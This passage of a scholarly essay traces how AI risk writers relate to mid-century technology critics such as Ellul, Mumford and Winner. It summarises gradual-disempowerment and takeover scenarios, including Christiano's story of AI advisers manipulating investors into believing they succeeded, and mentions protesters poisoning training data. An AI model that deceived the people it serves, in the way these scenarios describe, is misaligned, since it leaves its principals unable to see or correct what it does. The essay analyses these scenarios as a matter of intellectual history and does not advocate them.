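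The same numbers can also be used to check an objection. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post about traps of this kind, argues that the pessimism depends on wholly selfish actors and that making them 95 per cent selfish would help a great deal. That figure could mean that each firm values its rival's earnings at a twentieth of its own. In this game, dropping oversight would still be worth more than keeping it, by 5 to 3.15 if the rival kept it and by 1.05 to 0.25 if the rival dropped it. Keeping oversight would be at least as good in both cases only if each firm valued its rival's earnings at two thirds or more of its own. Firms that deal with each other for years may need much less goodwill, because each can punish the other later, so Nintil could still be right about many real situations.

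### What the numbers leave out

The game fixes what the firms want before they start. The critics claimed that technology changes what people want, which Winner called reverse adaptation.

Suppose both firms drop their oversight, and after ten years the managers no longer see the point of it. The people who knew how to do it have retired, and customers have got used to the speed. Each firm now values the outcome without oversight at 4 instead of 1. A modeller who studied the firms at this point would not find a prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer this outcome to the 3 they would get by restoring oversight. The regulator's penalty would now look like interference, but Marcuse would have said the firms were more thoroughly trapped than before.

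The race model has the same limit. In the model, a team's enmity stays constant throughout the race, but people who spend years trying to beat a rival may well come to hate losing more.

A modeller could let the figures depend on what the firms did earlier. But she would then have to choose whether to judge the outcome by what the managers wanted at the beginning or by what they want now, and game theory does not settle that. The critics at least saw that somebody had to make this choice. So a preference for models doesn't mean the critics had nothing to offer, although a modeller who never asked where the figures came from could easily think so.

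### How Dafoe repaired the thesis

Dafoe thought the older determinists had noticed real patterns but lacked a causal mechanism to explain them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared them to someone who observes that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, while the other scientists study wind and thrown rocks. The others can fairly ask how the Moon moves the water, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody can explain it yet. Dafoe explains the patterns in technology as a result of competition, a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism.

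The theory starts with a new technology that every group is free to ignore. A well-known argument against determinism is that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Suppose one group uses the technology to become richer or build a stronger army. The other groups need resources and security to maintain their way of life, and they now compete for both at a disadvantage. Some adopt the technology, and those that refuse gradually lose their resources to the groups that use it. In the end most surviving societies have the technology, and it can look as if it had spread by a will of its own.

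People can be free on a small scale and constrained on a large one. A few friends who want to make a new kind of art can make it. If they want it to be everywhere, they will eventually need money, and other groups must not be too opposed to it. A whole way of life needs far more resources and may also have to survive a hostile neighbour. Historians therefore see a choice when they examine one decision, but when they compare several centuries they see mainly the ways of life that survived.

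Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and said he would come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice, but it lasted only as long as foreign powers left them alone. Wiblin, his interviewer, added that because Japan was surrounded by sea, it had time that a people on the Asian steppe would not have had.

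Dafoe picked this case because it was clean, and he said that most are not. Wiblin objected that Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly designs its cities or sets its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined greatly, but thought that claims about national security still had force in domestic politics. He also thought that people anticipate competition. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than building planes to see which crash, and a government can likewise respond to the threat of a war that never comes.

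This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If people respond mainly to a threat they imagine, a constructivist can say that an ideology of military greatness or of capitalism is driving them, whether or not a rival exists. Dafoe acknowledged this methodological problem. It gives his theory a milder form of the weakness reviewers had found in Ellul's, since a supporter can always say that an uncompetitive society hasn't met its rival yet.

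Even so, the two theories differ about societies without rivals. On Ellul's theory the more efficient method still wins, whereas on Dafoe's such a society could safely reject it. The shoguns did reject one, which favours Dafoe, although Ellul could have answered that his claim was about modern societies. Dafoe's theory also repairs only part of the critics' thesis. It explains why societies adopt technologies they dislike, but does much less to explain why people come to like them.

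Dafoe's mechanism also helps in judging remedies. Many AI risk writers favour differential technological development, the speeding up of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's example was the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He also mentioned Winner's argument that nuclear power requires central control and strong security, while wind and solar power can be local. Winner had therefore proposed a reason for preferring one technology to another, much as Armstrong and colleagues did when they suggested favouring research in which shortcuts don't help. Dafoe thought differential development important but hard to carry out, because somebody has to find two workable paths, foresee where each leads, and persuade people with money to take the better one.

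Of the four later works discussed above, only *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Dafoe's article, and only in passing. If AI risk writers had mainly wanted theories with actors and incentives, they should have welcomed this one, and it might have led them to cite Winner and Ellul.

### Did informal writers cite the critics?

Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a good test because it contains no equations. It asks readers to judge whether a story about the future is plausible. In one passage, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use their wealth to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. These investors are in much the same position as the elite in Winner's book. Christiano also expects states that "put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily, which is Dafoe's theory in brief.

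He cites none of the critics and doesn't mention Dafoe either. He says early on that none of his concerns is new, but not who raised them before. Forum posts usually have few references, so a missing name means less here than it would in a journal article. *Gradual Disempowerment* is better evidence, because it also argues in prose and omits the critics despite its long reference list.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, was even less formal in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He described situations in which competition rewards whoever sacrifices some other value, so everyone ends up sacrificing it. He considered whether an authoritarian ruler could stop this, but doubted that the ruler's society could keep up with foreign rivals that accepted no restraints. He put his hope in what he called a Gardener, a being powerful enough to protect human values from competition.

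The title comes from a poem, written in 1955, in which Allen Ginsberg blamed the cruelty of industrial civilisation on Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children. In a passage quoted in the Language Log post *Moloch's bargain*, Alexander explains that nobody literally believes in the demon, but that imagining the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one. Winner had defended Ellul's way of writing about technique on similar grounds.

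The essay opens with Alexander's reading from that month, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ginsberg's poem and a piece by the philosopher Nick Land. None of these is by one of the mid-century critics, though he may have mentioned one elsewhere in so long an essay. But his choice of Ginsberg shows that he was willing to begin with a mid-century protest against the machine age that contained no formal model.

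People who built models also liked the essay. *Moloch*, a forum post by a member of the Future of Humanity Institute, called it one of the most beautiful and disturbing looks at the future the author had seen, and said the institute might do some research on the idea. The institute had published the race model the year before the essay appeared. Its researchers could probably have found a research topic in Ellul too, if they could find one in an essay about a poem.

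Like the modellers, Alexander and Christiano explain bad outcomes by what competition or trial and error rewards. Perhaps AI risk writers wanted this kind of explanation, with or without equations. That would be a reason to pass over Heidegger, who has little to say about incentives, but not Winner, who had written about the pressure of rivalry between nations.

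## Had the critics' predictions failed?

When AI risk writing began to grow, around 2000, its writers could compare the mid-century critics' claims with several decades of events. They might have decided that the critics had been wrong and weren't worth citing. If so, they would probably have been more willing to cite a critic who forecast little, such as Winner, and would probably have stopped citing other predecessors whose forecasts failed. Heidegger and Anders wrote little that events could contradict, but Marcuse, Ellul and Mumford made claims specific enough to judge.

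### Marcuse and the revolts of 1968

In 1964 Marcuse thought that advanced industrial society could contain any serious challenge to it. In the *Introduction to the First Edition* of *One-Dimensional Man*, he pointed to bipartisan politics, collusion between business and labour, and general acceptance of a national purpose. He no longer expected workers or owners to transform society, because both wanted to preserve and improve existing institutions.

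This picture was soon out of date. The Berkeley speech that impressed Winner came in December of the same year. The Vietnam War soon broke the American consensus, and in May 1968 a student revolt in Paris grew into a strike by as many as ten million French workers, members of the class that Marcuse thought had accepted the system.

Marcuse had hedged, however. He warned that the book would "vacillate throughout between two contradictory hypotheses": that society could contain change for the foreseeable future, and that some forces might break that containment. He thought the first tendency was dominant, but offered "some hypotheses, nothing more". On the last pages he put what hope he had in outsiders, such as the unemployed and persecuted minorities.

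Marcuse's best defence is that by change he meant essentially different institutions and a new direction for production. The French strikers won a 35 per cent rise in the minimum wage, and in June de Gaulle's party won a large majority. A system that responds to a revolt by raising pay is behaving much as Marcuse described. He was wrong to expect calm, but the institutions survived, as he had expected. His success is less impressive, though, because his two hypotheses covered almost every possible outcome.

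### Ellul and the supersonic airliner

Ellul made a bolder claim about politics. He spent less than a year on Bordeaux's city council after the war and concluded, according to *The New Atlantis*, that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy and could not change society. In *The Technological Society* he argued that industry and the military adopted automation simply because it had become possible, and that economic, political and moral considerations came afterwards.

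The American supersonic airliner does not fit this theory well. Boeing was designing it to fly at more than twice the speed of sound, and the federal government was paying most of the cost. Opponents objected to the expense, the noise and the sonic boom. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, although President Nixon supported the project, and Boeing abandoned it. Britain and France finished Concorde, but only their two national airlines bought it.

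Ellul could reply that efficiency still won, because a jumbo jet carried each passenger far more cheaply and Congress had merely stopped paying for the worse method. This is plausible, and it helps explain why Concorde never spread, but it also exposes a gap in his theory. The supersonic aircraft was better for speed and the jumbo jet for cheap seats, so somebody had to decide which measure counted. Ellul thought that comparing the methods was enough to settle the matter and that nobody really chose.

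Environmental law is even harder for him to explain. In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 per cent within five or six years, when no car ready for sale could meet that target. The industry won several delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Politicians had set the goal and left engineers to find the means, which is the opposite of reverse adaptation.

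Ellul might have answered that the law produced more technique, in the form of emissions tests, inspectors and an expert agency, while people drove as much as before. But if a law that restrains a technology counts as technique, no law could be evidence against his view. Ellul also campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism, which would have made little sense if such efforts never worked.

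A better defence of Ellul distinguishes a single technology from the whole system. The New Atlantis notes that Ellul did not deny that people operate machines and build roads, but thought that people gradually adapted to the demands of these techniques while governing them. A later essay in the same journal uses the American food supply in 2020 as an example. The journalist Michael Pollan had described two separate supply chains, one for shops and another for restaurants, schools and offices. When lockdowns shut the second, a farmer who sold millions of eggs in liquid form had no equipment to grade and pack them for shops, so he killed thousands of hens while many supermarkets were short of eggs. Nobody had wanted this or could quickly change it. But Pollan also described small farmers who had escaped the system, so Ellul was exaggerating when he wrote that "nothing at all escapes technique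 today".

### Ellul and the year 2000

Some of the worst forecasts in Ellul's book come from American and Soviet scientists, whose expectations for the year 2000 he reports in the last chapter. They included routine trips to the Moon, wholly synthetic food, and knowledge sent from electronic banks straight into the nervous system. A careless reader could easily hold these against Ellul, but he was making fun of them. He objected mainly that the scientists had not asked how society would have to change to accommodate such inventions. He predicted that only a totalitarian dictatorship could manage it, but this remains untested because the inventions did not arrive by 2000.

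Ellul also attached a condition to his main forecast. In his foreword he called it an extrapolation that "may be proved false by events", and said it would come true if people did not pull themselves together. But he wrote most of the book as though they would not. According to the later essay in The New Atlantis, his probabilities always feel like certainties.

Opinions of Ellul's foresight vary. The Acton Institute's review of *The Technological Bluff*, which he wrote some thirty years later, found him "as negative as ever" in the age of the computer chip. In the French futures journal *Futuribles*, Daniel Cérézuelle was kinder, crediting him with sensing the importance of technique as early as the 1950s. Ellul himself observed in *The Technological Bluff* that the wheel had "turned full circle" since 1954 and that there were now many writings on the subject.

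In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) predicted that a society like the one in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, where a computer rules a city, would never come about. He thought it was a mistake to treat technologies as human or to imagine them developing indefinitely. His prediction has not failed, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's takeover argument must think it reckless. It makes Ellul look more like an opponent of that argument than a forerunner of it.

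### Mumford and the personal computer

In 1970 Mumford expected ever more centralised control. He feared that those in charge would eventually use central computers to record everything people did. Computers were then large and expensive, and most belonged to governments, companies and universities. But in 1975 hobbyists could order a computer kit by post for about 400 dollars, and by the 1990s millions of families had a computer at home that no central office controlled. The Soviet Union, which fitted Mumford's description of a megamachine as well as any country did, broke up in 1991.

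Mumford's predictions look more accurate after people connected these machines to one another. People now keep their letters, photographs and a record of their movements on computers belonging to a few large companies. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed how much of this material American intelligence agencies could collect. Mumford could also have counted the hobbyists as part of the smaller-scale tradition he hoped to revive.

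But Mumford had not expected them to succeed on such a scale. For about twenty years the most important new machine was the personal computer, which moved computing power away from the centre. Many AI risk writers grew up in those years, and their experience of computers could easily have made Mumford seem out of date.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the limits of computers

AI researchers were much more familiar with the record of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used Heidegger's ideas to argue that their approach was mistaken. He relied mainly on *Being and Time* (1927), in which Heidegger argued that people ordinarily understand things by using them in familiar situations. Dreyfus concluded that a program following explicit rules could not capture this kind of understanding. Many AI researchers therefore came to know Heidegger as a theorist of everyday skill, and his essay on technology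 played little part in the dispute.

Dreyfus made his case in *Alchemy and AI*, a combative 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the model of an AI race, reviewed the 1965 predictions with two colleagues. They submitted their study to a conference in 2012 and then posted the part on Dreyfus to LessWrong as *AI prediction case study 2*. The table gives the main predictions, with some later events added.

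| What Dreyfus thought in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The optimism about AI would fade | It did, more than once |
| Good chess programs were a long way off | Mostly right: a program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997 |
| Computers could not cope with ambiguous language | Right for decades, but by 2012 programs could translate most passages understandably, and language models later did far better |
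| Digital computers might be near their limit, and intelligent machines would have to be non-digital | Wrong |

Dreyfus had a partial excuse for the last failure. He was attacking programs built from explicit rules, and the later successes with language came from systems that learned from examples. But those systems also run on digital computers, and he had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods. He later insisted that he had never called AI impossible. Armstrong and his colleagues saw no reason to accept this, because his 1965 paper strongly suggested a limit to what AI could do.

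At first most AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a rebuttal subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", and Dreyfus's opponents in the field were delighted when he lost to a computer at chess. Weizenbaum recalled that he was the only member of the AI community who would be seen having lunch with Dreyfus. Later some researchers changed their minds. Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired language programs of the period, came to accept much of the criticism and discussed Heidegger at length in a book he co-wrote in 1986.

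Armstrong and his colleagues also praised Dreyfus. They called many of his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and were especially impressed because he had no particular expertise in AI. They thought the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have allowed that he might be partly right. One of the three, Kaj Sotala, had worked on the study while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and MIRI announced its publication in *New Paper*. So people at the centre of AI risk research were willing to learn from Dreyfus, a Heideggerian, even though his boldest prediction had failed.

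A reader of the LessWrong post observed that a prediction that machines will never do something can be tested, unlike a prediction that they will do it someday. One machine that does it would prove the first prediction wrong. Ellul's claim that politics cannot redirect technique can be tested the same way, unless his defenders explain away every counterexample.

### The forecasts AI risk writers forgave

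AI risk writers also kept citing Good and Turing, whose forecasts for AI by 2000 had both proved too optimistic. In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation.

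AI forecasts in general had a poor record, and AI risk researchers had measured it. For the same study, Armstrong and his colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave dates. Over a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's. Nine volunteers also judged the forecasts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2009. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true, which the researchers called impressive because many of the forecasts were quite specific. Ellul and Mumford might not do badly if their predictions were judged as generously.

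A wrong date does little harm to Good's argument. If a machine can design a better machine, the intelligence explosion could begin in 2050 just as well as in 1999. The claim that politics cannot redirect technique is much more central to Ellul's theory than the date is to Good's, so a clear counterexample would do more damage. Someone could reasonably forgive Good and not Ellul, but that would be no reason to leave out Winner.

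Others have said that events overtook the critics. Evgeny Morozov, himself a critic of technology, wrote in 2013 that Ellul's sort of rhetoric was "long past its expiration date", though he was objecting mainly to talk about technology in general. The later essay in The New Atlantis sets out the optimists' case before answering it. In the optimists' view, the Soviet Union fell without anyone dropping the bomb, the digital revolution brought many benefits, and Ellul's choice between suicide and freedom now sounds antiquated. Neither author was explaining why AI risk writers rarely cited the critics, and the idea that failed predictions put those writers off is conjecture.

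### Is AI the exception?

If little of what the earlier critics warned about has happened, AI risk writers need a reason to think their own warnings will turn out differently. Kulveit and colleagues give the strongest one, though they do not direct it at the critics. They respond to the objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare by arguing that institutions, even under terrible regimes, have so far depended on people.

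Earlier machines left this dependence in place. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum is worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over both jobs.

If this argument is right, much of what the critics wrote could still hold. Ellul and Mumford may have been right about the pressures on people and wrong about the outcome, because institutions still needed the people they were pressing. The French strikers of 1968 won their pay rise because the factories stopped without them. If machines could have run the factories, the government might have waited for the strike to end. Kulveit and colleagues could have cited the critics as having described a danger that the need for human labour had so far held back.

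In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse had even considered the end of the economy's dependence on human labour. He quoted Marx's prediction that human labour in its immediate form would cease to be the great source of wealth, and that production based on exchange value would then collapse. Marcuse called automation the "great catalyst" of advanced industrial society, and thought it might or might not be explosive. He hoped it would free people from toil, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose bargaining power. The outcome depends largely on who controls the machines.

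People have often claimed that their own technology was unlike any before it. Winner complained in 1977 that "one observer after another" announced technology as something new, although medieval Europe had arguably been a sophisticated technological society too. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machinery would need less and less human labour. They thought the new era was as different from the industrial age as the industrial age had been from the agricultural age. American unemployment then fell from about 5 per cent that year to 3.5 per cent in 1969.

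Such failures are a good reason to be cautious about the next alarm, but they don't prove it false. Demand for American horses also survived several waves of new machinery. Railways increased it, because goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses and mules kept rising until about 1915. Then tractors and lorries took over nearly everything a horse could do, and by 1960 the number had fallen by almost nine-tenths. People are better placed than horses, since they can vote and own the machines, but their past success in finding new work doesn't guarantee that they will find more.

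The case for an exception therefore depends on whether AI can also do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. Labour's share of American output is a rough test. It held steady through all the earlier alarms, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall gradually towards zero. If AI takes over most of today's mental work and the share still holds steady, they will have been wrong in much the same way as the group that wrote to Johnson.

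## Who took up the critics after 2023, and did any argument change?

Since 2023 the mid-century critics have gained new readers, mostly people who already wrote about technology and wanted to make sense of AI. A few AI risk writers have also discussed them or their contemporaries. An argument about AI risk counts as changed here only if it gained a new definition, mechanism, forecast or remedy, not just more names. By this standard the critics changed very little. The most thorough challenge to gradual disempowerment came in August 2026 from a scholar who cited Winner as a source for the view he wanted AI risk writers to give up.

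### What Ellul's and Mumford's readers said about AI

The philosopher Nolen Gertz wrote about Ellul in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, in September 2023. Hollywood's screenwriters had gone on strike, partly because the studios would not negotiate limits on using AI to write scripts. Gertz thought studios that judge writers by how efficiently they produce profitable work would naturally want to replace a roomful of them with one person who edits a program's output. Students reason in much the same way. They see the essay as a means to a degree, the degree as a means to a job and the job as a means to money, so getting ChatGPT to write the essay is a quicker route.

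Gertz concluded that technique was a far more fundamental threat than AI. He argued that people had come to treat thinking, feeling and creating as tasks, which already concedes that a machine could perform them. He therefore objected to the usual question of whether researchers can align AI with human values. Because people's current values had given rise to AI, he thought people should ask whether those values suit their humanity. Marcuse would have approved of this new definition of the problem. But Gertz did not explain how to tell which values belong to people's humanity and which come from technique, so a researcher who agreed with him would not know what to build differently.

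Ellul had observed that automation often left workers with harder jobs. Gertz's explanation was that machines break down, so people have to build, watch and repair them, and end up serving the machines that were supposed to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues see machines' dependence on people as people's main protection, because owners who need workers for repairs have to keep them reasonably content. Gertz's argument describes older machines, which needed people to repair them. If AI learns to do the repairs, his argument no longer applies and people lose that protection.

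Gertz also rejected the common view of Ellul as a fatalist. In his reading, Ellul was pessimistic because he knew that human decisions drive technology, and he was challenging people to decide differently. Ellul saw three ways out, which were a nuclear war, an act of God, or people realizing what they had made. Gertz put his hope in the third but said little about what people should do next.

Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, used Ellul against the AI risk writers. The essay, on the radical website Ill Will, begins with two public warnings from 2023. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in AI research, and a one-sentence statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Azaïs noticed that the people building a technology were no longer claiming that it was neutral, let alone good. But he thought the story of a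 machine that turns on its makers discouraged a more rational criticism, that AI might enslave people or make them seem unfit for their own work.

Azaïs saw the all-powerful machine in this story as a distorted picture of how passive people already are. He argued that researchers break reasoning, speech and judgement down into tasks for a computer, and that people who live with the results begin to act like computers. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's question of who the user would be if the brain were a digital computer. Azaïs thought AI researchers had never worked out what people would use their machines for, and that the fear of replacement came from this omission. His remedy was to stop treating technology as sacred.

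This does not refute the takeover argument, because a story can be true even if it suits the people who tell it. Azaïs's argument is weaker when he calls replacement a false question. He reasoned that even if AI takes over a task, people still have to deal with the AI, so the important question is what it does to them. That is true of a patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic program, but less so of the companies Critch imagined, which trade mostly with one another and have hardly any people left in them.

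Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, wrote a much longer attack in *Against the Machine* (2025). He took his idea of the Machine largely from Mumford and also drew on Ellul. In his account, the Machine cuts people off from their past, their community, their home and their religion, and AI is its latest stage. Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, took seriously the possibility that AI's builders are giving a body to some spiritual power. He recommended that people decide which technologies to do without and keep to that decision. AI risk writers who do not share his faith cannot use the spiritual claim to explain how AI would cause harm, and one person giving up a smartphone does not slow down an AI company.

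In *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), Hugh Brosnahan, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, applied Mumford's ideas to AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and write a summary. Mumford had distinguished democratic technics, which extend people's abilities on a human scale, from totalitarian technics, which impose standard methods and central control. Brosnahan thought a scribe could serve either. It might free doctors to pay attention to their patients, but he expected hospitals to absorb the saved time quickly because they already cared so much about efficiency and paperwork.

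Brosnahan combined Mumford's ideas with those of the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the left half of the brain attends to things narrowly, in order to control them, while the right half takes in the whole. Brosnahan described technology as left-brain attention in solid form, with a built-in tendency towards control. He wanted to change the conditions in which doctors use scribes, and not the scribes themselves, but this is harder to do if every technology tends towards control, because better conditions will always be working against that tendency. Mumford avoided this problem because he thought some kinds of technology favoured democracy.

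The evidence in the paper is milder than its title. Brosnahan cites a follow-up study in which 84 per cent of doctors and 56 per cent of patients reported good experiences with scribes. Almost 40 per cent of patients said that the doctor had spent more time than usual talking to them. The scribes saved more than 15,700 hours in a year, but over 2.5 million uses that was only about 23 seconds each, which leaves very little saved time for a hospital to absorb. Brosnahan objects that hours saved and notes produced are the megamachine's own measures of success. That objection does not apply to the patients' reports of more conversation, which he accepts as a sign of what scribes could do.

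Even so, Brosnahan's forecast can be tested. Researchers could follow clinics that adopt scribes and see whether appointments get longer or doctors simply see more patients. An economist could have made the same forecast without reading Mumford, but reading Mumford led Brosnahan to ask what would happen to the time scribes save. Enthusiasts for scribes had mostly taken the answer for granted.

### Winner's complaint about Ellul

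Winner had brought the critics together in 1977, and by 2024 he was dissatisfied with Ellul, the most famous of them. In *Effective Resistance to Technology*, a paper for a meeting of the Jacques Ellul Society in Chicago, Winner (2024) observed that people had often organised against new technologies, including the Luddites and the opponents of nuclear power in his own time. Many of these movements also proposed alternatives, such as renewable energy. Ellul called for a rebellion against technique, but in Winner's reading he never said which devices to reject or what to build instead.

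Winner thought that Ellul's work should have been taken up in debates such as those over AI in offices, medicine and schools. But Ellul described so few devices that readers have to work out for themselves how to apply his ideas. Winner compared him with Marx, who had written a manifesto as well as a long treatise. Winner granted that Ellul's vagueness had one advantage, since a book that mentions few machines does not become outdated as machines change.

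Winner also suggested why the advice is missing. If technique dominates every part of life, it also dominates the search for alternatives. Instead of proposing any, Ellul turned to Christian faith, which he thought could bring hope to readers discouraged by his account of technique. Winner asked in his title whether Ellul rules out effective resistance, and answered, in effect, that Ellul leaves the matter to his readers. An official deciding whether to restrict an AI company would get more help from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, despite its simplifications.

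One of Winner's examples is discouraging. In the 1770s the indigenous people of San Luis Obispo, in California, set fire to the straw roofs of a mission whose Spanish priests had taken their land and forced them to work. The attack gave the priests a reason to build a better roof, and they rebuilt it with clay tiles.

Ellul's reputation has grown despite this gap. In *The Philosopher Who Foresaw AI*, Hoffman (2026) credited him with predicting the present because he thought technology had escaped human control and would one day enslave people. But Ellul also predicted that the computer-run city of *Alphaville* would never exist, so he did not foresee the AI that Bostrom fears. In *Jacques Ellul*, an introduction to a new Italian edition of the 1954 book, Demichelis (2026) argued more modestly that people needed the book more than ever because AI was spreading as an accomplished fact, without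 any democratic decision.

French publishers brought out an Ellul anthology of more than 1,200 pages and a volume based on a large conference held in Bordeaux in 2024. In *Jacques Ellul*, a review of both books, Caraco (2026) judged Ellul very useful for understanding AI and disinformation, but found his approach to action more individual than collective. Kingsnorth's approach could be described the same way, and both writers leave open what a parliament or a trade union should do.

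### What AI writers took from older critics

The closest engagement with an older critic is probably Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), which responds to C. S. Lewis. Lewis published *The Abolition of Man* in 1943, eleven years before Ellul's book came out in France. He distrusted talk of humanity's power over nature because he thought such power always belonged to particular people, who used it over others, especially later generations, whose minds they could shape. Eventually, he thought, a small group of "conditioners" would decide what everyone after them would value. These conditioners would have abandoned traditional morality, so only their own impulses would guide them.

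Carlsmith saw a resemblance between Lewis's conditioners and AI risk writers, who also hope to influence which values will guide the future. He disagreed with Lewis that people who reject an objective moral law have only their impulses to guide them, because someone who doubts such a law can still care about others and act on that care. But conditioners who care about others are still choosing other people's values, so Carlsmith went on to ask what it would take to shape the future without tyrannizing the people or machines who will live in it.

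This changed the argument. Lewis's objection is that success at alignment could itself be the danger, if alignment means only that an AI does what its makers intend. Other AI risk writers had worried about dictators using AI, but Carlsmith applied the worry to well-meaning people who want to make AI safe. Lewis was not one of the mid-century critics, though he resembles Melman, who also blamed particular people rather than technology.

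Dafoe explained the critics' main ideas in his February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He credited Winner with the thought that people who invent one technology after another may end up adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences". Dafoe saw some truth in this, but thought that people usually learn what a technology does after some years and adapt to it. His own theory dates from 2015, so in the interview he mainly introduced the critics to a new audience.

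Dafoe did add an example from AI. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so if one person had missed the breakthrough, somebody else would probably have made it soon afterwards. Ellul had claimed that technique enlarges itself regardless of who is working on it. In Dafoe's version, the timing depends on the price of computing.

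Joshua Krook, of the University of Antwerp, came close to the critics' subject from another direction in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which imagined an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their interests. Because the AI would make better decisions than they could, ignoring its advice about what to eat, whom to date or how to vote would seem foolish. People would gradually lose the ability to decide, and institutions would come to prefer the AI's decisions to people's own. Krook compared this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs.

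Krook counted this as an existential risk even if everyone is content, because he thought nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy. He pointed out that American slave owners had defended slavery by saying their slaves were happy. Marcuse had similarly discounted the satisfaction of comfortable workers. Krook based his idea of autonomy largely on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that people differ from animals in having desires about which desires to have. He also cited Byung-Chul Han, a living critic of digital technology who wrote his doctorate on Heidegger, for the idea that technology will orchestrate people's lives.

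Krook concluded that the biggest threat is that "humans will become more like machines". Gertz had said almost the same in Commonweal two years earlier, when summarizing Ellul's view. Krook did change the definition of catastrophe to include losing control to a benevolent AI, which most earlier accounts would not have counted. But if autonomy is worth more than any reward, an AI that acted in people's interests would refuse to make all their decisions. For his scenario to happen, people would have to insist on handing those decisions over, or the AI would have to be wrong about what is good for them.

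Sometimes a recent writer borrows only the title of an older warning. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, titled one section of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) "Player piano", after the Vonnegut novel about automation that Winner had discussed. The section is about AI and jobs, and its argument would be the same without the title.

### The missing opposition

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thought the structural argument left out people's likely response to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examined two works in detail, Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He welcomed their attention to politics, culture and the economy, but thought they drew on the social sciences only superficially. He thought they remained "essentially technologically deterministic" and that this made their forecasts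 unlikely to come true.

Jedlička cited Dafoe on the meaning of determinism, and Winner for the view that technology develops more or less autonomously and overpowers society. This is unfair to Winner, who denied that anyone in his tradition thought technology ran itself. Jedlička said he also used "determinism" to mean a way of writing scenarios that gives most weight to technical momentum. That charge is easier to support, because Kulveit and colleagues rely on what they call "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". But incentives are social causes, so "determinism" is a misleading name for the fault.

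Jedlička's most important objection is that the two scenarios include positive feedback but no negative feedback. With positive feedback, a change strengthens itself, as when AI companies spend their profits on weakening the rules that restrain them. With negative feedback, a change provokes something that holds it back, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for tighter rules. In both scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone fights back.

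He expected resistance partly because people act on what they believe. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Robert Merton, who wrote the introduction to Ellul's book, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Beliefs about AI could have similar effects, whether or not they are accurate. Jedlička observed that if a company lays people off, what the public thinks caused the layoffs may matter more politically than the real cause.

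Angry people can also organise. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. His recent ones include hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI companies' training data, and the screenwriters' strike. He thought the professionals now at risk might be better placed to organise than earlier workers. Eventually, people whose living depends on the AI industry might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who had lost work or independence.

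Personal feelings could strengthen either side. In one study that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend them. Others may rebel if they feel that a machine is telling them how to live, a response that psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička's term "social singularity" means a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed regulation would not qualify. Because the expectation alone can trigger it, a social singularity could come before the technology that people fear and even prevent it. A prediction of runaway AI might therefore turn out false because enough people believed it.

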